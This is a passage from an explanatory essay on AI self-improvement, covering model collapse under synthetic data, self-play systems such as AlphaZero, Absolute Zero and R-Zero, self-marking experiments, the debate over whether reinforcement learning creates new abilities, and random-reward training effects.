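Fresh human text removes the third premise, because it can bring back something that earlier models lost. In the example with the 1% expression, suppose 10 of every 100 new texts come from people. The expression then has about a 10% chance of returning in each round, so it will probably return eventually, but it may take many rounds.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a more general version of this process. Their model estimates the average and spread of a bell curve. Each round adds a batch of real and synthetic examples to the pool, without labels to show which are which. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the estimates approach the true values if every batch contains any fixed share of real data, even 1%. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. If no new real data arrives,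 the error stays within a limit but doesn't disappear.

As long as less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error shrinks about as fast as it does with purely real data. Learning slows sharply when the synthetic share rises above half.

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Increase in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | About 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
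| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About a million billion times |

A guarantee that holds only after a million billion times as much data has no practical use. Turgeman and Tirer also trained a small image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. It improved on its starting quality whenever they kept adding real pictures, but never without them. When the share of generated pictures was high, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

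*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) also finds a critical point at one half, for models that learn to classify examples using some labels from people and others from the previous model. Suppose the correct rule is that numbers above 5 are "large", but the previous model puts the boundary at 6. If that model supplied 60% of the labels, most numbers between 5 and 6 in the new data have the wrong label. The standard method chooses the rule that agrees with the most labels, so it keeps the mistake no matter how much data it gets.

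Amin and colleagues proved that other methods can learn the correct rule at any level of contamination short of 100%, if there is no limit on computation. In their set-up, these methods can use earlier models' predictions, which helps because a label that contradicts the previous model must have come from the correct source. So the standard method is partly responsible for the failure, not only the data. It is less clear how to apply this to a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

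Other results seem to point in opposite directions. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in a simplified prediction task, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. To see how such a small share can do this, suppose 1% of measurements always come out 10 units too high. The average then stays 0.1 units too high no matter how many measurements someone collects. In Turgeman and Tirer's process, by contrast, the model that supplies the synthetic data gets more accurate from round to round, so the errors in that data shrink too.

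The assumptions can also matter more than the share of human data. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a common statistical method can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also proved that without some of these assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even when the original data remains in the training set.

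Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier work underestimated how much human data is needed, because its measure of distance between models nearly ignores differences spread over many rare outcomes. Their own formula guarantees stability, but with ordinary sampling and a rarest outcome of 1%, it requires more than 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. The formula gives a sufficient amount, not the minimum, so a smaller ratio might work just as well. Marchi and colleagues call the minimum an open question.

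Experiments with language models suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters as well as the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on rephrased web text mixed with natural text did not make models worse. Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch often did make them worse, especially when there was little data overall. This fits the earlier results on rewriting, since a rephrased document still contains most of what its human author put into it. However, these results cover only one round of training, so they can't show what would happen over many rounds.

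### Measuring what is lost

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the levelling off as evidence that collapse was avoidable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model trained on 90% synthetic data would probably count as collapsed, even if its error keeps shrinking.

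The photocopier analogy fits when developers train each model only on the previous model's unchecked output. It leaves out that they can keep the original human data, add more of it and discard bad output. Heusser's claim that tools and tests don't solve the problem is therefore too strong, although his worry about the web has some basis. He cites a report that about half of new web content is AI-generated, which is close to the level at which learning slows in simple mathematical models. Those models assume unfiltered text, so the figure can't be used to predict how a real model will turn out.

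Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic text to lose some rare material without becoming useless. Nobody knows how much they will lose. Average scores are a poor guide because rare cases barely affect them. Suppose 1% of the questions on a test concern an uncommon dialect. If a model's accuracy rose from 90% to 91% on the other questions and fell from 60% to 20% on the dialect questions, its overall score would still rise from 89.7% to 90.3%.

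To detect such a loss, specialists need separate tests with enough rare cases, and human text from outside the training data for comparison. They also need to decide which kinds of variety matter, since a model can keep a wide vocabulary while its stories all follow the same plot. This choice could matter more than the average score for people who speak an uncommon dialect or have a rare disease.

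Finding the cause of a loss of variety is harder still, because companies rarely publish their full training mixtures and reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), existing studies describe how collapse develops but provide no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. To test whether synthetic data made a new model's text less varied than an old one's, a specialist would therefore need to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of synthetic data, which is very expensive at the scale of the leading models.

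## Models that set their own problems and mark their own answers

STaR and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from their own attempts, but people supplied the problems and the answer keys. In self-play, a model supplies its own opponents or problems, and in some versions it also marks its own answers. The best-known example of self-play is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in 2017 by playing against itself.

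### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found rules of thumb for Go that were good enough for a strong program, so DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used no such records and started from random weights and the rules of each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

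For any position, AlphaZero's neural network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before it moves, the program tries out many continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 20%, but the search finds that A loses the queen four moves later. The search then mostly explores B, and training shifts the network's probabilities towards B. When the game ends, training also moves the network's predictions towards the actual result, which the rules determine. If the network had predicted +0.4 for a position in a game it went on to lose, training lowers that prediction. The next search then starts from better estimates.

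AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, though 5,000 specialised chips were generating its practice games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also found the twelve most popular human openings on its own.

Much of this success depended on features of board games. The rules define winning, so the final score can't diverge from the goal as a reward model's score can. A program that plays itself always faces an opponent of equal strength, which keeps the games from being too hard or too easy. It can also test any move by playing on, which requires only computing. A language model that sets its own problems has none of these advantages unless its developers find a substitute for the rules.

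### Absolute Zero and the program that runs code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the programming language Python as the substitute. One language model both proposes tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short program, an input and the output the program produces. For example, the program might double a number and add 3, so the input 5 gives the output 13.

1. The model, acting as proposer, reads some of its earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input.
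2. Python runs the program twice. If it works and gives the same output both times, that output completes the task.
3. The model, acting as solver, sees part of the task and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output 13, find an input that gives 13, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks the solver's answer. Any input that really gives 13 counts as correct, even if the proposer had a different one in mind.
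5. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks of useful difficulty.

The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9 and one solved half the time earns 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues trained a programming model with 7 billion weights this way. Its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on human-made problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only programs. Larger models gained more, with average scores rising 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

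The gains did not extend to every task. Qi and colleagues later gave logic puzzles to two of the released 7-billion-weight models, which solved 5.1% and 8.5% of them, while a conventionally post-trained model of the same size and family solved 18.1%. The models had different starting points, so the comparison wasn't controlled, but it is a reason not to treat the benchmark gains as a general improvement in reasoning.

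The "zero" in the name refers to the training problems. The base model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and Python supplied every correct answer. The researchers chose the kinds of task and the rewards, and supplied one starting program that returns its input. They say the model could have started without this program.

Most of the improvement came from practice on checked tasks, and little from learning to set better problems. A general 7-billion-weight model scored 45.4 when the researchers trained it only to solve problems, and 46.8 when they trained it to set them as well.

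### R-Zero and the majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the program that runs code. It uses two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. No outside source supplies the correct answers, so the Solver answers each question ten times and its most common answer is treated as correct.

The Challenger trains first, and it earns the highest reward for questions where half of the Solver's answers agree. It then writes 8,000 questions, and a program keeps those where three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions with GRPO, treating the majority answer as correct. Then the process repeats.

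A majority vote can be a good answer key. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer will usually be the most common one. But the vote gets less reliable as questions get harder. Huang and colleagues measured this by having two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, check samples of the answer keys. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion weights.

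| Rounds of training | Average mathematics score | Answer key correct, according to GPT-4o | Answer key correct, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not reported | 42% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth reversed more than a third of it. Smaller models peaked earlier. A worsening answer key can't fully explain these declines. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline after a round in which about 71% of its key was correct, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving with a key that was only about half correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of model collapse also contributed.

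An outside check may not always give better results. On the same 4-billion-weight model, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics by about three points, probably in part because it practised on mathematics questions rather than programs. R-Zero also worked well as preparation for training on human-made problems with correct answers. A model that went through both scored up to 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the human-made problems.

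### Producing an answer and recognising one

A model can improve by marking its own answers if it recognises right answers better than it produces them. Some answers are easier to check than to find. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 could try dividing it by each prime number in order, and would succeed on the 24th attempt. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. A model that often fails to find the factors could still mark its attempts reliably and train on the successful ones.

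For other tasks, checking an answer is little or no easier than producing it. If a model gives 1643 as the date of an obscure battle and has nothing to consult, it can only check the date against the same weights that produced it. Recognition may still be slightly easier than recall, as it is for a person taking a multiple-choice test, but checking again won't supply a date that was missing from the model's training data.

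The gap also depends on the model, since one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gains nothing from marking them.

### The knights and knaves study

Qi and colleagues studied self-marking with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Anna says, "Ben and I are both knaves." A knight couldn't truthfully say that, so Anna is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben must be a knight. With eight people there are 256 possible combinations, but checking a proposed solution only takes one pass through the statements. A model that marks its own answers could exploit this gap between the difficulty of solving and checking.

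The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution 16 times. In the main version, a solution was marked right if the model approved it at least 60% of the time and wrong if the model rejected it at least 60% of the time. The researchers discarded the rest. They then trained the model to favour a solution marked right over one marked wrong for the same puzzle. For comparison, they repeated the training using the true answers instead of the model's verdicts. A single round of training used only puzzles with two or three people, while the tests included puzzles with up to eight.

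| Training | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| One round of self-marking | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Self-marking with criticism and revision | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Self-marking on easy puzzles, then harder ones | 44.8% | not reported |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| True answers on easy puzzles, then harder ones | 53.3% | not reported |

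The best self-marking method gave the smaller model about 60% of the improvement it got from true answers. True answers mattered most on the harder puzzles. When the model marked its own solutions to the easy puzzles and the researchers supplied true answers only for the harder ones, it also reached 53.3%. A developer with few correct answers might therefore do best to save them for problems the model can't yet mark reliably.

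Even inaccurate marking can help a model improve. In a sample of 100 solutions, the 4-billion-weight model accepted 26 of the 50 right ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. It got about 62% of the easy puzzles right, so at these rates about 67% of the solutions it accepted would be correct, compared with 57% of those it rejected. That difference is small, but its effect can build up over many training pairs. After one round, the model's marking had improved along with its answers, and it accepted 31 of the 50 right solutions and only 9 of the 50 wrong ones.

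A model with 1 billion weights accepted 16 of the 50 right solutions and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless. Its accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%.

In the revision method, the model criticised its own solution, rewrote it, and trained on cases where its verdict changed from wrong to right. This brought the 12-billion-weight model to 52.8%, almost level with the 53.6% it reached with true answers. However, this compares several steps of revision with a single round of true answers. The smaller model gained another 6.7 points from a second round of true answers on harder puzzles, and the larger one might have done so too. A 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family fell well short of its result with true answers, rising from 17.3% to 19.4% with either form of self-marking but to 30.6% with true answers.

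Self-marking also helped less on a broader set of reasoning problems, some of which had no simple answer to check. After training on these, the 4-billion-weight model gained 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on another, but scored about the same on a third. Qi and colleagues think the model couldn't reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, though they say this needs further testing.

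Small practical choices can matter as much as the size of the model. When a model with 27 billion weights marked 60 solutions to the logic puzzles, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 90% depending on how the researchers worded the marking instructions. Someone inexperienced with such systems could easily test only one set of instructions and wrongly conclude that the model can't judge its own work.

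### Ten rounds of self-criticism

A model can also criticise and rewrite an answer repeatedly without further training. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that unless the model receives outside evidence, it merely rewords its text and describes the result as improved. A chess program also works in a loop, but the rules determine the outcome of the moves it considers, and a theorem prover checks each step against axioms.

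Chen and colleagues had models from three companies criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds on four kinds of task. They report that the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. When they added one outside verification step in the third round, the answers began to change substantially again.

This measures how much the answers changed, not how much they improved. A model that has correctly worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 should stop changing its answer, so a decline in changes isn't always a failure. Self-criticism can also correct errors. In a sample of 100 solutions to the logic puzzles, one round of revision turned 27 wrong solutions into right ones and 12 right ones into wrong ones, a net gain of 15. The difference probably lies in the task, because a puzzle contains everything a model needs to check its own solution, while many requests to a chatbot don't.

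### How confident mistakes grow

Self-marking is most dangerous when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" ten times, giving 404 seven times and the right answer, 408, three times. A majority vote marks 404 as correct. Under the GRPO formula, each 404 gets an advantage of +0.65 and each 408 gets −1.53. Training on these values makes the right answer less likely, and it discourages each right attempt more strongly than it encourages each wrong one. In the next round, 404 will probably win by a larger margin. With a true answer key, training on the same ten attempts would have the opposite effect.

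*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) identifies this as a general problem when a model's confidence helps determine its reward. The model over-rewards the mistakes it is most confident about, which makes it more confident in them. The researchers reduced the problem by combining the judgments of several different models and taking account of where they disagreed. Their results came within 3.6% of those from training with true answers. The method works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

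R-Zero's filter gives some protection by removing questions on which eight or more of the ten answers agree. This excludes the model's most confident mistakes, along with many correct answers. Using separate models as Challenger and Solver also seems to help. When Huang and colleagues used a single model for both roles, its score peaked after one round, and its answer keys were less accurate throughout. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

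Errors of this kind can build up even when people supply the questions. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tracked two mathematics models that trained repeatedly on answers they had selected themselves. Over three rounds, the smaller model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little gain or made the models worse.

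### How self-set problems narrow

A model that sets its own problems can also stop producing a useful variety of them. Training rewards the Challenger for questions of the right difficulty, so if one kind of question reliably earns a high reward, it will write more of that kind. The Solver may then become very good at only a small part of mathematics. Chess gives more protection because a player with a narrow repertoire loses to an opponent that finds its weakness, but the Challenger's basic reward doesn't penalise it for ignoring geometry.

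Huang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for repetition. A program groups questions with similar wording, and each question loses reward in proportion to the size of its group. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25. Removing the penalty lowered the final mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. But the program compares wording, so it could miss questions that use the same trick in different words. Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its earlier tasks and instructs it to produce different ones. Removing those examples lowered the mathematics score of the general 7-billion-weight model from 38.4 to 33.1.

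Yu and colleagues tested how varied models' questions are without any starting material. They had several models write 1,000 questions each and estimated the number of distinct kinds in each set. The two most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored about 12 and 11. A standard collection of 175 starting tasks scored 20, and questions generated with examples from the whole collection scored 29. In this test, even a small amount of outside material made the model's questions much more varied. Yu and colleagues warn that starting material can also introduce biases, which later rounds may amplify.

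### Two rooms without books

A mathematician locked alone in a room for a year with only paper and pens may prove theorems that nobody knew before, because the axioms she remembers determine which theorems follow and she can check each step herself. A historian in the same position can't find out what is in a letter he has never read. He may still write a better account of what he already knows, and he might even notice that a minister who was in Madrid on a certain day could not have signed a treaty in Vienna that day.

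If the mathematician misremembers an axiom or keeps overlooking the same error, she may spend the year confidently producing nonsense, as a self-marking model can. Giving her a proof checker would prevent most of this, but she couldn't use it to find out whether anyone else had already proved her theorems.

Tasks resemble one room or the other depending on what settles whether an answer is right.

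| Task | What settles it | Which room it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | The rules | The mathematician's |
| Proving a stated theorem | Axioms and rules of logic | The mathematician's |
| Writing a program that sorts a list | A proof, or running the program | The mathematician's, with a computer |
| Dating an unpublished letter | An archive | The historian's |
| Finding out whether a drug lowers blood pressure | A trial with patients | The historian's |
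| Writing a joke that teenagers find funny | Teenagers | Mostly the historian's |

AI research involves both proofs and experiments. A model can derive a faster way to do a calculation and prove that it gives the same result. Finding out whether a new training method produces a better model usually requires training a model and testing it. A self-improving AI system could run that experiment itself, but it would still need the chips, the time and a sound test.

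Developers can also give these models a search tool. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer and a solver start from the same base model. The proposer writes questions that require several searches, and the solver learns to find the answers. Nobody supplies training questions or answers, yet the system can obtain facts that were never in its weights. How well it learns then depends partly on whether the documents it finds are accurate.

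Answers are harder to mark automatically when their quality depends on people's reactions. Yu and colleagues found that most self-play studies have stayed with subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to go further by training a judge alongside the Challenger and Solver, with the help of predefined pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A judge might learn a great deal about humour from the jokes in its training data, but without new information from people it can't learn that teenagers no longer find those jokes funny.

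## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

A model can score higher on a mathematics test because it has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Specialists have argued since 2025 about which of these explains the gains from reinforcement learning. If training on scored attempts only makes existing abilities more reliable, the gains from self-improvement will run out, and further progress will need a better base model, a teacher or some other outside source. If it can create new abilities, each round of training could prepare the model to learn from harder problems in the next.

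The claim that a model already had an ability before reinforcement learning means little without a number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however tiny, so a base model could in principle write any proof by luck. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) accepts that even picking tokens completely at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Some popular accounts say that training "adds nothing that wasn't already there", which depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Others say that a model "taught itself to reason", which leaves out how much the base model could already do.

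### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems in a test. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a trained model always solves 40% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Its base model can solve 70% of the test's problems, but each attempt at one of these has only a 10% chance of success.

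| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 40% |
| 5 | 29% | 40% |
| 10 | 46% | 40% |
| 50 | 70% | 40% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the ninth attempt. For someone who asks a question once, training has made the model nearly six times as likely to answer correctly. But the trained model can no longer solve three in ten of the problems, which the base model could solve given enough attempts. That loss matters in practice if someone can pick out the right answer among fifty. A programmer with a good set of tests often can, but a person asking for medical advice usually can't.

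### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and one of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion. The models had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem, depending on the test. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts.

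The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves with GRPO and tested it on competition problems that they had kept out of the training.

| Training steps | Right with one attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in the first column, with little loss in the second. The next 300 steps raised the first column by 3.2 points and lowered the second by 4.4.

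On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published sample of programming problems, a trained model solved only one that its starting model had missed.

A loss of variety probably explains part of the decline. A model might tackle geometry problems with algebra 90% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time. If algebra works on most of the training problems, training makes algebra more common everywhere, including on the few problems that only a diagram can solve. If the model's use of diagrams falls from 10% to 0.1%, its chance of trying one at least once in 64 attempts falls from over 99% to 6%. This may have happened in the experiment by RRV and colleagues, where reinforcement learning alone lowered the share of problems solved in 64 attempts. They prove that when training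 makes a failed choice less likely, most of the lost probability goes to the model's other likely choices, so a model that has practised several methods has another one to use when one fails.

Variety is only part of the explanation. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's, its performance recovered only a little. Distillation had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if DeepSeek-R1 had supplied something new.

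### Lucky guesses

At large *k*, some successes are luck. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Over 1,024 guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 64%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. They compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, and had a smaller model judge the reasoning several times. By this stricter measure, the curves no longer crossed on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and the trained model stayed well ahead up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two other mathematics tests, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training did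 not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because that test includes a lot of physics and the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Yue and colleagues read some of the base model's solutions to check whether its right answers were lucky guesses. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that the model got right, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. For the hardest AIME problems the figure was 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole result, but they still make the AIME result doubtful because so few of those problems were checked by hand. Wen and colleagues' evidence has a different weakness, which is that it relies on an AI judge.

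### When training does add something

Another reply, from ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, is that the early experiments stopped too soon and kept to one subject. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL as evidence that long training can uncover behaviour the base model doesn't show even when sampled extensively. According to Wen and colleagues, however, the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some loss at large *k*.

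*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related report from the chip maker NVIDIA, illustrates what "prolonged" means. The company trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 136,000 problems from five areas, using roughly 16,000 hours of chip time. Accuracy with one attempt rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These are large gains for such a small model, but accuracy with one attempt can't distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the experiment didn't test what a base model can reach by itself.

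A later paper, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found real gains in ability, measured with 128 attempts at each problem, only when base training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This would explain much of the disagreement, because ordinary mathematics and programming are common in the text that base models learn from, while the studies that reported new abilities mostly used unusual, artificial tasks.

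When a problem lies beyond that edge, the model makes no successful attempts, so there is nothing to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by adding solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. So the edge can move, but in this case the model had outside help. Qi and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about models that mark their own answers. They write that self-marking may bring out hidden abilities, but in their experiments it didn't reliably teach a model to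 solve much harder problems.

New abilities might also come from combining old ones. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 20 from 2, 3 and 7 as (7 + 3) × 2. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved games with more numbers than they had trained on, and used arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training.

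This also seems to have limits. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning enabled a model that had seen examples of two-part chains to solve chains of three to five parts. A model that had learned the same skills only separately didn't improve at all. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising skills separately wasn't enough. However, *Select and Improve* notes that an earlier study found the opposite, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

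The length of training seems to matter too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Even before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training mostly taught the model to lay out its answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

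### Training with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how easily a rising score can mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and several different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
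| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain was already in the model. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing a short Python program and predicting its output without being able to run it. The model did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model lacked the skill.

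It is harder to explain why coin-toss rewards favour one habit over another, since on average they push every attempt up as often as down. Shao and colleagues point to the limit on how much one round of training can raise a probability. With a limit of 1.2 times, a choice at 5% can rise only to 6%, but a choice at 90% cannot reach the limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Common habits can therefore grow at the expense of rare ones. Without the limit, random rewards no longer helped reliably.

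This explanation is disputed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), other researchers calculated that the effect is too small to explain the gains, and saw gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family. A third group suspects memorisation. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers. Results on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the cutoff for the model's training text, fit this suspicion. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that exam, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

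In most of Shao and colleagues' tests on Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards helped little or made the models worse. Many studies of reinforcement learning had used only Qwen models, which are good and free to download. Someone testing a self-marking method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone would have seen a gain of 27.1 points and might have credited the marking, although random rewards produce most of that gain. The same caution applies to both sides of the dispute about new abilities, because Yue and colleagues used mostly Qwen models and Wen and colleagues used only Qwen models.

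Random rewards have since become a research tool. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses them to measure how much ability training can draw out of a model when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In one test, the questions were strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended strongly on whether they came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

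In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with a version in Lean. Nobody had found a proof before, so the training text couldn't have contained one, which shows that a model can do more than repeat its training text. But this doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after reinforcement learning, because a base model trained on a great deal of mathematics may already have learned every technique that a new proof combines.

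Both descriptions can be true of the same change. Suppose a proof takes 100 correct choices in a row. A base model that makes each choice correctly half the time would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 95%, it succeeds about once in 170 attempts, and a proof checker can identify the successful one. Training has only made the model more reliable at choices it could already make, yet it can now prove something it couldn't before. It had to become reliable on shorter problems first, because practising on this proof alone would have produced no successes to learn from.

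We can't tell from the published proof how much reinforcement learning contributed. The size of the base model, the tools, the number of attempts and the way of choosing among them may all have mattered. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and computing power and see how far it got. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because the base model might fail simply by not following instructions.

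### Where an expert reading is needed

A non-expert can safely say that reinforcement learning with a reliable check often makes a model much more likely to be right on the first try, and that this gain alone doesn't show the model has a new ability. A non-expert can also safely call the general question open, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, so it may not hold for the far larger models that leading companies train.

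Judging whether a particular experiment found a new ability takes more knowledge. The first thing to check is whether the "before" score was fair. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning with scores that others had measured for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when that model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no extra training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to wording that Shao and colleagues could raise its score considerably by adding meaningless placeholder text. A specialist would try several prompts before crediting the training, and would check whether the result holds for a second model family and on test questions newer than the model.

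## When an improved system makes the next improvement

In the training methods described so far, people design the training and a model supplies attempts, text or problems. AI systems now also do part of the design work by writing code and running experiments for the models that will replace them. This is different from a model training on its own output, though news reports often conflate the two. One example is The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The 80% refers to code that Anthropic adds to its production software. Claude's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, so Claude could write all of that software without changing itself.

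### How training supplies skills for research

A training loop, such as a run of reinforcement learning, changes the weights of one model. In a research loop, an AI system helps change how a company makes models, for example by writing faster training software or testing a new idea. The company uses the result for its next model, often months later.

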